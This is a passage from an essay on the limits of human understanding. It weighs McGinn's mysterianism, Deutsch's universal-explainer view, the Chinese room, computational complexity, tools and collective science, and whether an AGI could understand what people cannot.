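In 2003, the philosopher Uriah Kriegel developed a thought like Dennett's into a direct argument against McGinn. Roughly, he argued that people understand a problem only if they understand what would count as a solution, so a problem they understand cannot be closed to them in McGinn's sense. In *Human cognitive closure and mysterianism*, Demircioglu defends McGinn and finds Kriegel's argument unconvincing. A mysterian can at least reply that a description of a solution may contain much less than the solution itself. For example, "whatever makes it clear why this brain activity hurts" describes what a theory of pain would have to supply without providing the theory.

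### How much a mysterian has to know

Declaring a question closed to human minds seems to require knowing a lot about its answer. In a later essay, McGinn wrote that an explanation of consciousness would need a level of description between experience and physical hardware, and that people probably could not invent one. Dennett answered that researchers were already developing one. They describe what the brain does as software, much as a programmer can describe a program without mentioning the chips that run it. This won't persuade people who doubt that software explains feelings, including McGinn. But Dennett also accuses McGinn of dismissing a whole field's concepts without examining them, and that objection doesn't depend on whether software explains feelings.

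McGinn could reply that he only has to know about human minds, since his argument concerns how they form concepts. But he also has to know that P is not a spatial property. Similarly, a person can know that a metal detector will never find a certain box without knowing where the box is, but she has to know that it isn't metal. McGinn's main reason for thinking that P isn't spatial is that nobody can imagine a spatial property that would remove the mystery. Du Bois-Reymond gave much the same reason in 1872, and McGinn's has the same weakness.

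A more cautious mysterian could point only to the long failure to explain consciousness and to how baffling it seems, without saying why it is closed to people. This version requires no knowledge of what P is like, but it has less to support it. McGinn himself calls long failure suggestive but hardly conclusive, and he concedes that a similar claim about matter now looks wrong. John Locke concluded in the seventeenth century that people could never have a true science of matter or learn what solidity really is.

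Vlerick and Boudry argue that McGinn confuses struggling to grasp a theory with being unable to produce one. People might one day have a true theory of consciousness that they cannot grasp intuitively, which is how many physicists regard quantum mechanics. In their view, McGinn overlooks this possibility and so takes bewilderment as a sign that people will never find a true theory.

The charge fits the passages they quote from his 1993 book, which are mostly about how confusing the subject is. It fits the 1989 argument less well, because a person who cannot form the concept of P could not write down a theory about P at all, whether or not she would have grasped it. But even that argument includes a step about space that depends on what people can imagine, and physicists have often written down accurate theories about things nobody could picture.

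### Questions that people cannot ask

If monkeys are not baffled by electrons, then people would not be baffled by things equally far beyond their own understanding. Dennett's objection therefore applies only to questions that people can state, and they would not notice the others. The mathematician Richard Hamming made a similar point when he wrote that dogs can smell things people cannot, so it should not be surprising if there are thoughts people cannot think.

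The astrophysicist Martin Rees wrote that some aspects of reality may be beyond the capacity of human brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. The physicist David Deutsch rejects this view as a step back toward belief in magic. In Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?*, the journalist John Horgan sides with Rees, arguing that natural selection shaped people to reproduce rather than to understand black holes.

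In *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?*, the physicist David Wolpert (2022) extends the comparison down to ants and the single-celled paramecium. A paramecium cannot conceive of a question, let alone answer one. Wolpert asks whether a full description of reality might need ideas that are as far beyond people as the idea of a question is beyond a paramecium. If evolution gave people roughly the abilities their ancestors needed, it would be a remarkable coincidence for those abilities to be enough to understand everything else. The success of science does not rule out such a limit, because scientists can test their theories only against the parts of reality they can think about.

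Wolpert also doubts that tools remove the limit, since they may extend the abilities people already have without adding new ones. He regards language as perhaps the most important of these tools but still finds it "horribly limited". That would limit mathematics too, because people ultimately have to express it in language.

Wolpert faces the difficulty of using human concepts to reason about what they leave out. Nobody could confirm his suspicion that some answers are closed to human minds by producing an example, because anyone able to describe the example would already have thought of it. Animals provide indirect support, since every other known species misses most of what people know. But chimpanzees have no writing, no mathematics and nothing close to human language, and the step from having none of these to having all of them may have no counterpart above the human level.

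### What a different kind of mind could reach

Mysterians think a machine could solve a problem that people can't only if it differed from them in the right way. McGinn calls a problem relatively closed if some possible minds could solve it and others could not, and absolutely closed if no possible mind could. Arithmetic, for example, is closed to armadillos but not to people. He thinks most problems that defeat some kind of mind are only relatively closed, but he is undecided about consciousness. To solve that problem, a mind might have to think about brains and experiences the way mathematicians think about numbers, without relying on the senses or introspection, and he would not be surprised if no such mind were possible. On this view, a machine that only had more of the abilities people already have would fail on the same problems, and a network that learns from human writing starts with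 many human concepts.

A thought experiment by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, quoted in *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2021), shows how a learner's construction can matter more than its size. LeCun imagines a surgeon cutting an infant's optic nerves, each with about a million fibers, and reconnecting the fibers in a random order. The brain would receive all the same signals, but its visual areas rely on neighboring fibers to carry neighboring parts of the scene, and LeCun is certain that the child would never learn to see as well as other people. A simple artificial network that connects every input to every unit in its next layer would learn as easily from the scrambled signals as from the ordered ones, because its design doesn't depend on which inputs are neighbors. The same design usually makes it need more examples to learn from ordinary pictures,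 so Chomsky's point about abilities and limits applies to machines too.

Yampolskiy concludes that people are not general intelligences. He defines AGI as a system that can learn anything any other agent can learn, which requires far more than doing all human work. Such a system would surpass people by definition, but the definition does not show that anyone could build one. Fodor's argument suggests that nobody could, because a machine is also finite and structured, so some thoughts would be closed to it too. Yampolskiy's examples of tasks that unaided people could never learn also do not show that any answers are closed to human minds. For example, a program can estimate a patient's age and smoking status from an image of the back of the eye. Doctors may be unable to do this by looking, but they understand the result.

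Wolpert considers hierarchies in which every mind, however much it improves, has stronger minds above it. A superintelligence in such a hierarchy would have its own questions that it could not ask, and some stronger mind would find them easy. He also raises the idea of asking our AI successors what people have missed. They might be able to show that they knew something people did not, for instance by correctly predicting the results of experiments that every human theory got wrong. They could explain what they knew only if a human sentence could express it, and Dennett and Fodor would disagree about whether one could.

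## The view that people can understand anything that can be explained

David Deutsch, the Oxford physicist who founded the theory of quantum computing, rejects the mysterians' view. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that every person is a universal explainer, able in principle to create and understand any explanation. In his view, an AGI would be one too. It might think much faster than people, but it could never have an idea that people couldn't understand.

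In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *David Deutsch*, Deutsch divides the argument into a claim about hardware and a claim about software. The hardware claim is that brains are universal computers, so they can run any program an AGI could run. Brains differ from an AGI's hardware only in speed and memory, and people can add to both. The software claim is that human thinking can produce any kind of explanation. If both claims are true, a person and an AGI can produce the same range of explanations.

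### Brains as universal computers

Computational universality is the ability of a device, given enough time and memory, to run any program that any computer can run. Even a machine that can only read a symbol, change it, move to the next one and keep its place in a list of instructions can imitate a supercomputer, one step at a time. When Alan Turing described such a machine in 1936, he modeled it on a human clerk doing sums on squared paper. So a person with enough paper and patience can do what the machine does.

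Deutsch also relies on a stronger claim from physics. He tells the psychologist Steven Pinker, in Joseph Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, that a universal computer can perform any computation that any physical object can perform. An AGI and an alien's brain are both physical objects, so neither can compute anything that a universal computer can't.

Deutsch rejects the objection that an alien might have a special organ for certain ideas that no amount of ordinary brain could replace. He gives the example of a person born without whatever part of the brain produces love or mathematical insight. That part affects the rest of the brain only by sending electrical signals and changing the levels of certain chemicals. A device that worked out which signals to send and which chemicals to adjust could do the same job, giving the person the missing ability.

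The philosopher John Searle objected that people have always compared the brain to the most impressive machine of their day, including steam engines and telephone exchanges, and that the computer is only the latest metaphor. Deutsch replies that a computer, unlike a steam engine, can simulate other things in general, including, as far as physicists know, anything neurons do. The physicist Roger Penrose disagrees and suspects that brains use physics no computer can simulate. If he is right, brains can do things computers cannot, which gives little support to the claim that an AGI will surpass human understanding.

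### From computing to explaining

A new universal computer understands nothing. Deutsch agrees, and tells Pinker that it mainly lacks knowledge. Someone could program it to speak any language, but it doesn't come with one. So the claim about hardware does little to support this view unless the software in human brains can create whatever knowledge an explanation requires.

Deutsch thinks people can understand anything that can be explained, because he believes this ability arrives in a jump. He compares it with systems for writing numbers. If a system has a separate symbol for each large quantity, there is always a largest symbol, and anyone who wants to go much further has to fall back on tallying. Inventing another symbol only raises the limit. Making a digit's value depend on its position removes the limit, so ten digits are enough to write every whole number. Deutsch thinks human thought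 made a similar jump. People guess at explanations and criticize their guesses, an account he takes from the philosopher Karl Popper. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), he argues that every thinking being, human or artificial, must create knowledge in fundamentally this way.

Anyone can inspect the rule for positional numbers and see why it covers every case, and computational universality has an exact definition and a proof. But nobody has defined "explanation" precisely enough to prove that some program can produce every explanation, and nobody has a copy of the human program to examine. In an essay on the Oxford Martin School's website, Deutsch himself writes that no brain on Earth is close to knowing how brains do what they do. He concedes in the 2011 book that he is only guessing when he expects every true AI to be a general-purpose explainer. He assumes there are no levels in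 between because he knows of no plausible argument for them.

Patel suggested a cat as an example of something in between. A cat may work out, without another cat to copy, that it can open a door by climbing onto a counter and jumping on the handle. That looks like guessing and testing on a small scale, and if a cat can have a limited kind of creativity, people might have a larger but still limited kind. Deutsch thinks genes gave the cat an elaborate program that works in surroundings no cat has met. He says cats cannot tell stories, and he considers storytelling the same kind of activity as explaining. But programs now write stories and poems, which makes the distinction he draws harder to see. He denies that ChatGPT is creative, and Pinker disagrees, citing a poem about electrons that Deutsch had put on his website.

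### Is an incomprehensible region like the supernatural?

Deutsch also argues against people who, like Martin Rees, compare human minds with a chimpanzee's. If people lack only speed or memory, computers can help them, as pencil and paper have for centuries. To claim that people lack something no computer could supply, he writes, is "tantamount to an appeal to the supernatural." He considers a realm that only superhuman minds could explain no better than the myth of Persephone, because anyone could invoke such a realm whenever an explanation was hard to find.

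Deutsch gave Patel a similar example. Suppose someone claims that a robot replaced Patel a minute ago and is now reciting a script. An observer might have no experiment to refute this, but has no reason to believe it without an explanation of why it would be true. Deutsch wants the same kind of explanation from anyone who claims that people will never understand something. He accepts limits that mathematicians have proved, such as the existence of questions that no procedure can settle. Even if the laws of physics contained a function that nobody could evaluate, he says, physicists could write it into their equations and study its properties. They would be unable to make some predictions but would still understand the law.

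The comparison with the supernatural is unfair in one respect, because the region Rees has in mind could obey exact laws, just as atoms obeyed quantum mechanics before anyone worked it out. The demand for an explanation is more reasonable, but McGinn and Fodor tried to meet it, so Deutsch has to answer each of their reasons.

Deutsch's more positive argument is that everything regular in nature has an explanation. According to Barnum's (2012) review of *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch concludes from this that problems are solvable, and that people fail to solve them because they haven't acquired the knowledge they need. Even if that is true, a machine might be able to acquire that knowledge when no person could.

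### The Chinese room

Searle's best-known argument, published in 1980, is about a man who knows no Chinese and sits alone in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass him questions in Chinese. He looks up the shapes, copies out the shapes the rules prescribe and passes them back. The rules are so good that the people outside think they are corresponding with a native speaker. The man is running a program for Chinese conversation, but he still doesn't understand Chinese.

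Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding. The usual reply is that the man is only one component, and that the whole system of man, rules and paper understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorize the rulebook and work outdoors. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't know what the symbols meant. Searle's critics say there would then be a second, Chinese-speaking mind running in the man's head. Deutsch, who tells Pinker "I am a computer program," has to side with the critics because he thinks human minds are programs.

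But the critics' reply creates a problem for his hardware claim. If the Chinese conversation were replaced with an AGI's thoughts about some difficult theory, a person could carry out every step by hand. Even if a mind somewhere in the process understood the theory, she might finish knowing no more than when she began. Universality shows that a human brain could in principle host an AGI's understanding, but not that the person would share it.

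Deutsch could point out that the man can learn Chinese, as many English speakers do. But he would learn it by connecting words with things and guessing what people mean, and the rulebook wouldn't help. So the example shows that Deutsch's argument depends almost entirely on the claim about software.

### Thirty-two million years for one second

The Chinese room is also unrealistic about time. Suppose a machine performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a person reproduces its work by hand at one operation a second, without sleep or mistakes. One second of the machine's work would take her 10¹⁵ seconds, or about 32 million years. An hour of its work would take her about 114 billion years, more than eight times the age of the universe. If the machine's program had a trillion parameters, she would first need about 32,000 years to copy them out at one a second. At 500 to a page, they would fill two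 billion pages.

Carlsmith's central estimate for the human brain is also 10¹⁵. By that estimate, her own brain does as much computing each second as the machine she is imitating, but she can't redirect it to run the machine's program. She can follow the program's instructions only through slow, deliberate thought. Everyone agrees that a person is a universal computer in this very weak sense.

Deutsch does make an exception for speed and memory. He told Patel that some problems would take longer than the age of the universe to solve. How much this exception matters is disputed, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) that it matters a great deal. Philosophers often ask only whether a computer could perform a task at all, while complexity theorists ask how quickly the time and memory needed grow as the task gets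 larger. Aaronson thinks the answer often changes the philosophical question.

One of his examples is a program that holds a conversation by looking up each reply in a table of every possible exchange. The table would be finite, so the program is possible "in principle." But even if each exchange were only a hundred characters long, using 26 letters and a space, there would be about 10¹⁴³ of them, and the visible universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. In another example, someone claims to know a prime number larger than the largest one on record, namely the next prime after it. Her description fits exactly one number, and a simple program would eventually find it. Aaronson thinks she still doesn't know the number, because she has no fast way to produce its digits. By the same standard, a person who would need 32 million years of work to reach an explanation can't understand it in any useful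 sense.

Aaronson's argument doesn't show that people and machines belong to different classes, however. Complexity theorists are mainly interested in how the resources needed to solve a problem grow with its size, and they usually ignore fixed multiples, even one as large as 10¹⁵. By that standard, a patient clerk and a supercomputer are much alike, and many problems are hard for both. The multiple matters because people have limited lifetimes. Someone who did nothing but follow the machine's instructions for eighty years, or about 2.5 billion seconds, would reproduce 2.5 microseconds of its work.

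### People as a weaker class of machine

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that people are in practice in a lower class than a superintelligence, though he grants that they would be in the same class if they had infinite time. He compares people to a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states and no other memory. Such a machine cannot check whether the brackets match in expressions of every length, because it has to count how many are open and will eventually run out of states. A machine that can keep adding memory can check expressions of any length. People hold about seven items in short-term memory, and Yampolskiy imagines a machine that holds a trillion. Its memory would also be finite, but compared with theirs it might as well be infinite, and he expects people to fail to follow some of its explanations.

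This describes a brain working alone better than one aided by writing. A person with a pencil can keep a tally of open brackets and check ten thousand of them. Writing helps less if understanding an explanation means seeing how its many parts fit together, because a person can hold only a few in mind at once. Mathematicians get around this by giving a complicated structure a name and treating it as one item. Nobody has shown that this will work for every explanation, or that it will fail for any particular one.

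Yampolskiy also argues that simplifying an explanation can make it inaccurate. For example, a program might decide on a loan by weighing a hundred facts about the applicant. A report of all hundred facts and every number in the program's network would be exact but useless. Reporting only the two most important facts would make the explanation clear, but it would be inaccurate because the other 98 also counted. He adds that no compression method can shorten every message without losing information. There are 2ᴺ strings of N binary digits and only 2ᴺ − 1 shorter strings, so at least one can't be matched with a shorter string of its own. Some decisions may therefore have no accurate explanation simpler than the whole model that made them.

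Yampolskiy calls a decision incomprehensible if no human can completely understand a fully accurate explanation of it. Very little human understanding would meet that standard. A physicist who explains the pressure of a gas by its moving molecules leaves out the path of each molecule, and she understands the gas better as a result. The point about compression also applies to every mind, so it gives machines no advantage over people. Yampolskiy himself says that another AI would have trouble with such explanations, and that a system may not understand its own decisions.

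His argument is stronger for explanations that are merely too long. A good player can follow a chess program's proof that sacrificing its queen forces checkmate in twelve moves, but nobody could follow a proof that covered billions of possible replies with no pattern to group them.

### Differences between people

If every person is a universal explainer, nearly everyone should be able to understand what the cleverest people understand. Patel doubts this. He cites a survey in which 21 to 24 percent of American adults scored at the lowest level of literacy and, by his account, could not find the expiry date on a driver's license or total a bank deposit slip. He asks whether they could learn about quantum computing.

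Deutsch said yes. He accepts that severe brain damage can put a task out of reach, but thinks a quarter of the population is far too many people to have a hardware fault. People without such damage have different knowledge, interests and habits of thought, and they would have to learn much of a new culture before they could begin on the physics. He compares them with the podcaster Brett Hall, who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to do the work. Some of Deutsch's relatives had to migrate, and they quickly learned languages they had never expected to speak. He also guesses that intricate changes to an ape's neurons could give it a fully human mind, though he thinks it would be highly immoral to try.

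Patel replied by citing studies of identical twins who grew up in different families. He put the correlation between their IQ scores at 0.8, about the same as when people take the test twice on different days. Deutsch answered that researchers cannot control for everything. He suggested that adults might unknowingly respond to something in a child's appearance, which twins share, and that this treatment might affect the child's IQ. Patel pointed out that parents would then have to be responding reliably to a trait that no researcher has identified.

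Pinker takes the genetic evidence more seriously than Deutsch does. He says genes account for some of the differences between people in practically every measurable psychological trait. But he agrees the influence may be indirect. A clever child may spend more time in libraries and stay in school longer, so part of the apparent genetic effect comes through what the child reads and hears. When Walker asked whether inherited differences limited people as universal explainers, Deutsch said they would if the claim about inheritance were true, but he thinks studies that divide everything between genes and environment leave out creativity.

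Deutsch's explanation of the twin results seems strained, but the results don't refute him. They measure how far genes account for differences in scores within a group, and are only weak evidence of what anyone could learn with unlimited time and good teaching. An inherited limit can sometimes be overcome, as glasses correct short sight that runs in families. If genes mainly affect speed and memory, Deutsch could accept the twin studies and still hold that everyone can understand the same things.

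His view is very hard to test. If someone studies quantum computing for years and still doesn't understand it, he can always say that she lacked motivation, background or time. He admitted to Patel that no experiment could disprove his broader claim that all interesting problems are soluble, because it is a philosophical theory.

### Adding to the brain

Deutsch answers that people can add speed or memory wherever a lack of either limits them. He expects the technology that makes AGIs faster to speed up human thought too, and notes that people have used technology to help them think since they invented writing and tallying. Patel doubted that anyone could extend a brain so easily. Implants let some paralyzed people control a cursor, but that is very far from giving someone a second brain's worth of memory.

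The reply also concedes that if people need extra hardware to follow an AGI's explanation, the brains they were born with could not follow it. Deutsch and the people who think brains are too small would then agree about the unaided brain and disagree mainly about how easily people can improve it.

For Deutsch's purposes, extra hardware would have to take part in a person's own thinking. He quotes a remark he attributes to Einstein, "My pencil and I are more clever than I." A mathematician who writes down her intermediate results reads them back and reasons about them, so the pencil helps her understand. If she gives a computer the whole problem and it returns one correct number, she has the answer without the explanation.

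Suppose it does, and she adds 1 percent to her mental capacity every day, so smoothly that she never notices the change. After 1,000 days she has about 21,000 times her original capacity, and her original brain provides less than 0.005 percent of the total. By then she may understand things that no unaided person could. It seems fair to call this human understanding, because she remembers her old life and changed gradually, as a child does in becoming an adult. But an adult's grasp of calculus doesn't show that she could have followed it at age four. If her friends had refused the extra hardware, she might have no way to explain her new ideas to them.

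This wouldn't trouble Deutsch much, since he uses "people" to mean all thinking beings, including AGIs. In that sense, if an AGI devised a theory that no unaided human could follow, a person would still have understood it. This definition makes his claim easier to defend, but the claim then implies much less about what humans will come to understand.

Deutsch's argument does defeat the idea that some concepts must be beyond people merely because people are finite computers of a certain kind. An AGI would be a finite computer too. Anyone who thinks it could understand something that people never will needs a more specific reason, such as McGinn's account of how people form concepts, or the possibility that some explanations are too long for a human life and memory.

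Even when no such barrier exists, people may never find the explanation. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch writes that early humans had brains capable of creative thought, yet for hundreds of thousands of years a typical generation invented nothing. He blames cultures that suppressed every new idea. He also told Patel that unlimited horizons do not guarantee that people will make progress, or that they won't start to decline tomorrow.

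## The view that tools and groups carry understanding past the single brain

If early humans already had much the same brains as modern scientists, the difference in what they discovered must come mostly from something outside the brain. Some philosophers therefore think the debate is wrong to focus on the brain alone. Vlerick (2014), in *Biological constraints do not entail cognitive closure*, argues that judging the limits of knowledge by the unaided mind is like judging how much a crane can lift by the strength of its operator. McGinn once compared mental abilities with physical ones, noting that people walk easily, swim with effort and shouldn't even attempt to fly, but Vlerick answers that people do fly, in airplanes.

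### Which limit each aid relieves

Writing makes up for a small memory. Most people cannot multiply two four-digit numbers in their heads, but a ten-year-old can do it with pencil and paper, because the page keeps the intermediate results.

Mathematics adds precision, which helps separate theories that can sound much alike in words. In both Newton's theory and Einstein's, the Sun's gravity keeps Mercury in its oval orbit, but the calculated rates at which the oval itself slowly turns differ by 43 arcseconds (about a hundredth of a degree) a century. Astronomers had measured the turning well enough to tell that Einstein's figure was right.

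Instruments extend the senses. Nobody can feel a gravitational wave, but detectors with arms several kilometers long can register changes in length much smaller than the width of a proton, and physicists read the result as a line on a graph. Computers do calculations that would take a person many lifetimes.

People who divide up the work can learn more together than one of them would have time to learn alone. The philosophers Khalifa and Goldberg, in *Do Scientific Communities Understand?*, trace the sources of one paragraph in a review article about why hunger makes animals more aggressive. Some sources show the effect in zebra finches and other species. Others help explain it, for example by identifying neurons that sense glucose in the brain circuit for aggression. The paragraph draws on twelve papers with 67 coauthors in total. Few people could have done all that research themselves,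 but anyone with the right training can read the paragraph in a minute.

### Combining the aids

A telescope can send images to a computer, which analyzes them with mathematics written down a century ago, and another group can use the results to design a better telescope. Boudry and colleagues think this ability to combine aids matters more than any single aid. Ten aids allow 1,023 combinations, and twenty allow more than a million. Boudry and colleagues suggest that other animals may be like adding machines, which can do only what they were built to do, while people with their tools may be more like a programmable computer.

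They conclude that the burden of proof lies with the pessimists. Anyone who says a problem is beyond human understanding should have to show that no combination of aids, including aids not yet invented, would bring people any closer to solving it. Vlerick makes the same demand and points out that Aristotle could not have imagined the tools that led to relativity.

This is a fair demand to make of McGinn, who claims to know that people will never explain consciousness. But nobody could meet it, because nobody can list future inventions, so a pessimist's failure to meet it doesn't show that the problem can be solved. The number of combinations doesn't show this either, because endless combinations of the wrong tools may never give a solution, as with doubling the cube. Boudry and colleagues accept that some parts of reality may stay out of reach, and say only that it is premature to announce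 which.

McGinn could reply that people lack the right kind of thought, and that aids only give them more processing power. Vlerick answers that aids also change how people think. Immanuel Kant argued in the eighteenth century that the human mind could conceive of space and time only as separate and absolute. If that had been a fixed limit, nobody could have thought of relativity. Einstein did, with the help of mathematics and other people's measurements. McGinn might still say that Einstein only revised ideas about space, while the property that explains consciousness isn't spatial. But the example does show that people can change a way of thinking that seems built in.

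### The visitors of 40,000 years ago

Boudry and colleagues imagine extraterrestrial anthropologists who came to Earth 40,000 years ago to report on what humans might one day understand. They would have found small bands of hunter-gatherers who knew a great deal about local plants and animals but had no writing or mathematics. Boudry adds in an article for The Conversation that these people were wrong about nearly everything on a larger scale, including the causes of disease and the seasons.

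The pessimists among the visitors reason that humans evolved among medium-sized objects that move slowly in weak gravity. Space around them is so nearly flat that evolution has built flat geometry into their brains. They can't see most single-celled life, and they have never been near a very massive object or traveled close to the speed of light. The visitors therefore report that curved space-time and quantum physics will remain beyond humans as long as their biology stays the same.

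Human biology has hardly changed since then, and physicists now teach both subjects to students. The visitors may have described the unaided brain correctly, but they wrongly assumed it would always have to work alone.

The story is a good warning against confident predictions, but it proves less than it may seem to. If the visitors had written the same report about chimpanzees, it would still be correct today. The story also includes only successes, since nobody can list the discoveries people missed because they never thought of the question. And the visitors would have been right about humans for a very long time, since a follow-up expedition 30,000 years later would still have found no physics.

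### Quantum mechanics as a test case

Quantum mechanics, the theory of atoms and smaller things, is perhaps more famous than any other theory for being impossible to understand. The physicist Richard Feynman thought it safe to say that nobody understands it. Boudry and colleagues therefore use it to test how far aids can extend people's understanding.

In quantum mechanics, unlike in everyday life, giving something a second way to happen can make it less likely. Each way has an amplitude, a number that can be negative or complex (involving the square root of −1). Physicists add the amplitudes and then square the size of the total to get a probability.

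For example, physicists can send single particles of light toward a detector by two routes. In an ideal version, the amplitude is ½ for one route and −½ for the other. If they block either route, the particle reaches the detector a quarter of the time, because the square of either amplitude is ¼. If they leave both open, the amplitudes add to zero and the particle never arrives. Anyone who can do the sum can predict this, but it is very hard to picture how opening a second route could keep the particle away.

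Physicists write quantum mechanics in more than one way. Most describe a particle's state as a vector, a kind of arrow, in an abstract space that can have infinitely many dimensions. A few use Wigner functions, which look like ordinary probabilities except that they can be negative. The two methods make the same predictions, and according to Boudry and colleagues, physicists don't try to agree on which gives the "true" picture. That describes daily practice fairly well, though some physicists and many philosophers still argue about what the theory means.

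Physicists get some feel for the theory through analogies. Students first learn to picture an atom as a tiny solar system, then learn why that picture fails. They do the same with Niels Bohr's improved version before they reach the modern theory. Analogies can also build on one another. The solar system was itself hard to imagine when astronomers first proposed that the Earth goes around the Sun, and Newton explained orbits with another analogy, a cannon on a high mountain. The faster the ball leaves the cannon, the farther it lands, and at a high enough speed it keeps falling around the Earth without landing.

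Werner Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, which limits how precisely a particle can have both a position and a momentum, is easier to understand by comparison with sound. A very short burst of sound has no definite pitch, because squeezing a wave into a small space or time requires a mixture of wavelengths. For any wave, the spread in position (Δx) and the spread in wavenumber (Δk, a measure of how closely packed the crests are) obey the rule Δx × Δk ≥ ½. A quantum particle's momentum is its wavenumber multiplied by ħ, a tiny constant of nature, and this link is the only part of the argument specific to quantum mechanics. Multiplying both sides of the rule by ħ gives Heisenberg's principle, Δx × Δp ≥ ħ/2, where Δp is the spread in momentum.

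Practice also helps beginners, who at first have to trust the mathematics and calculate even trivial results. Once they become experts, they can often sense that an answer is wrong before finding the mistake, and can estimate roughly what sort of result to expect. That comes close to passing de Regt and Dieks's test of intelligibility, even though experts always need the mathematics and may never be able to picture what it describes.

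Quantum mechanics therefore supports Vlerick and Boudry's point against McGinn, that people can be baffled by something and still have an accurate theory of it. But physicists were fortunate that quantum particles behave so much like waves, which were already familiar. Their success is weaker evidence that people could develop an accurate theory that resembles nothing they know.

### Cumulative culture

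The anthropologist Joseph Henrich thinks people owe their success as a species less to individual intelligence than to learning from one another. Each generation copies what the last one knew and sometimes improves it, so over time a group can build up techniques that no member could have invented alone. The psychologist Michael Tomasello adds that people can do this because they are unusually good at working out what others are thinking.

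In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), Henrich gives the example of bitter manioc, a root that can release cyanide. Tukanoan cooks in the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash it, then leave part of it for two more days before baking it. This method protects people even if they have never heard of cyanide. Boiling alone would remove the bitter taste, so a cook who stopped there to save time might think the root was safe, and the slow poisoning could take years to appear.

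This is strong evidence that groups can find answers beyond any one member. It is weaker evidence about understanding, because the method worked for generations before any chemist could explain it. A society that followed an AGI's instructions could, like the cooks, rely on methods it can't explain.

### People using AI

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply similar reasoning to AI in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as normal technology* (2025), where they write that "human ability is not constrained by biology." They focus less on intelligence than on power, the ability to change one's environment, and argue that people's power has always come from technology. By that measure, modern humans are already "superintelligent" compared with ancestors who had nearly the same bodies and brains. They regard AI as another such technology and see no useful sense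 in which it is more intelligent than people who use it.

They accept that people are slow. In chess, a person working with a program can hardly do better than play whatever it recommends. But they think few tasks depend so heavily on speed, and that people can leave the fast parts to narrow tools while staying in charge of the whole, as in nuclear reactors.

Narayanan and Kapoor also make testable predictions. They expect that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. An experiment in which someone gives up a £20 bonus to charity is a poor test of the prediction about persuasion, since people often give to charity anyway. In both areas, they think so much depends on chance that people are already close to the best possible performance. If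 so, AI would fail to do much better than human teams because chance limits every mind, not because the teams have some special ability.

Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison is fairer than one between a machine and a single person with no tools. But whether it leaves people a role depends on how much discovery resembles chess. If the best way to do science were to accept whatever the machine proposed, people using AI would still be powerful, but they might understand very little of what they were doing.

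### Who understands the result

A library contains more than any reader knows, but it doesn't understand anything. Many philosophers think understanding means grasping how the parts of something fit together, and if no member of a group grasps this, it is hard to see what else could. None of the ten people who each read a tenth of a ten-million-page proof would grasp how the whole proof fits together.

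Scientists usually avoid it by passing on their results without most of the work behind them. A reader of the paragraph on hunger needs only the main findings of twelve papers. The 67 coauthors behind it therefore don't have to explain their work to one another, which they could never all do, since they would form 2,211 possible pairs. Publishing still spreads knowledge much more slowly than copies of a neural network share it, and the reader has to trust experiments she didn't see. It also works only if each specialist can state a finding briefly. Ten summaries would not be enough if every page of the long proof depended on details from all the others.

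Tools raise a similar difficulty when people rely on them for most of the thinking. Vlerick discusses a color-blind man whose wife tells him which objects are red. He can sort them correctly without seeing the color, much as a chemist detects acid with litmus paper. Vlerick takes this as evidence that people can have access to things their own faculties would miss. But the man depends on his wife for each new object, and a scientist could depend on an AI in the same way. In The Conversation, Boudry recalls an extreme case from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, in which a giant computer gives 42 as the answer to the ultimate question, and nobody knows what it means.

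One reply is that understanding doesn't have to belong to an individual. Boudry and colleagues endorse Dennett's suggestion that the opposite view is a prejudice that comes from admiring the lone genius who has everything worked out. On their view, no single physicist understands every detail behind the discovery of the Higgs boson, but the community of physicists does.

Malfatti (2022), in *Understanding phenomena*, argues that a group can understand something that none of its members understands. On her account, understanding a phenomenon requires having an intelligible theory or model that gives accurate information about it, and endorsing that theory for good reasons. Going along with a theory for convenience, as someone might accept astrology for an evening to entertain dinner guests, is not enough.

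Malfatti first imagines a panel of experts who must recommend a treatment for COVID-19. Each prefers a different account of the disease, so they settle on the one that everyone ranked second, and it turns out to be right. The panel thus endorses an account that none of its members endorses. Malfatti sees two weaknesses in this example. The panel's choice came from a voting method more than from the evidence, and the panel was lucky to be right.

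Malfatti's better example is a group of science teachers who privately deny that people are causing climate change. Their school asks them to answer students' questions about it, so they study the scientific reports and agree that, as a group, they will follow the scientific community. Any of them can explain how cycling to school helps, but none of them endorses the theory. Malfatti concludes that the group understands climate change even though its members don't.

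The example shows that a group can be committed to a theory that its members reject. It doesn't show that a group can understand a theory that is too complicated for any of them, because Malfatti stipulates that every teacher finds the theory intelligible. The ten readers, by contrast, may all believe the proof, but none of them can follow the whole of it.

Khalifa and Goldberg see no need to suppose that scientific communities themselves understand anything. They think the statement that a community understands something should be taken loosely, to mean that at least one member understands it, partly thanks to the community, and has communicated it in the way the community expects, usually by publishing. In this sense astronomers as a community understood the planets' orbits in 1543, because Copernicus did and had published his theory, even though most of his colleagues rejected it. Khalifa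 and Goldberg leave open whether smaller groups, such as laboratories, might be different.

Uygun Tunç's *The subject of knowledge in collaborative science* (2023) similarly argues that groups produce knowledge together but individuals possess it. *Collective Scientific Knowledge* (2012) finds strong support for the claim that science needs groups to produce knowledge, but more mixed support for the claim that groups themselves have knowledge. If these writers are right, tools and colleagues can greatly extend what a person understands, but some individual must still understand it.

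An AGI could satisfy Khalifa and Goldberg's condition by itself if it learned from scientists' papers, published its own results in the usual way and counted as a member of the scientific community. People could then say that science understood something that no human did.

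## The view that evidence and computation limit every mind

On this view, the human brain is only one limit on discovery, and another limit often stops people first. A machine that did its own research might think very fast, but its cell cultures would grow no faster than anyone else's, and it couldn't analyze data that nobody had collected.

### What extra intelligence cannot replace

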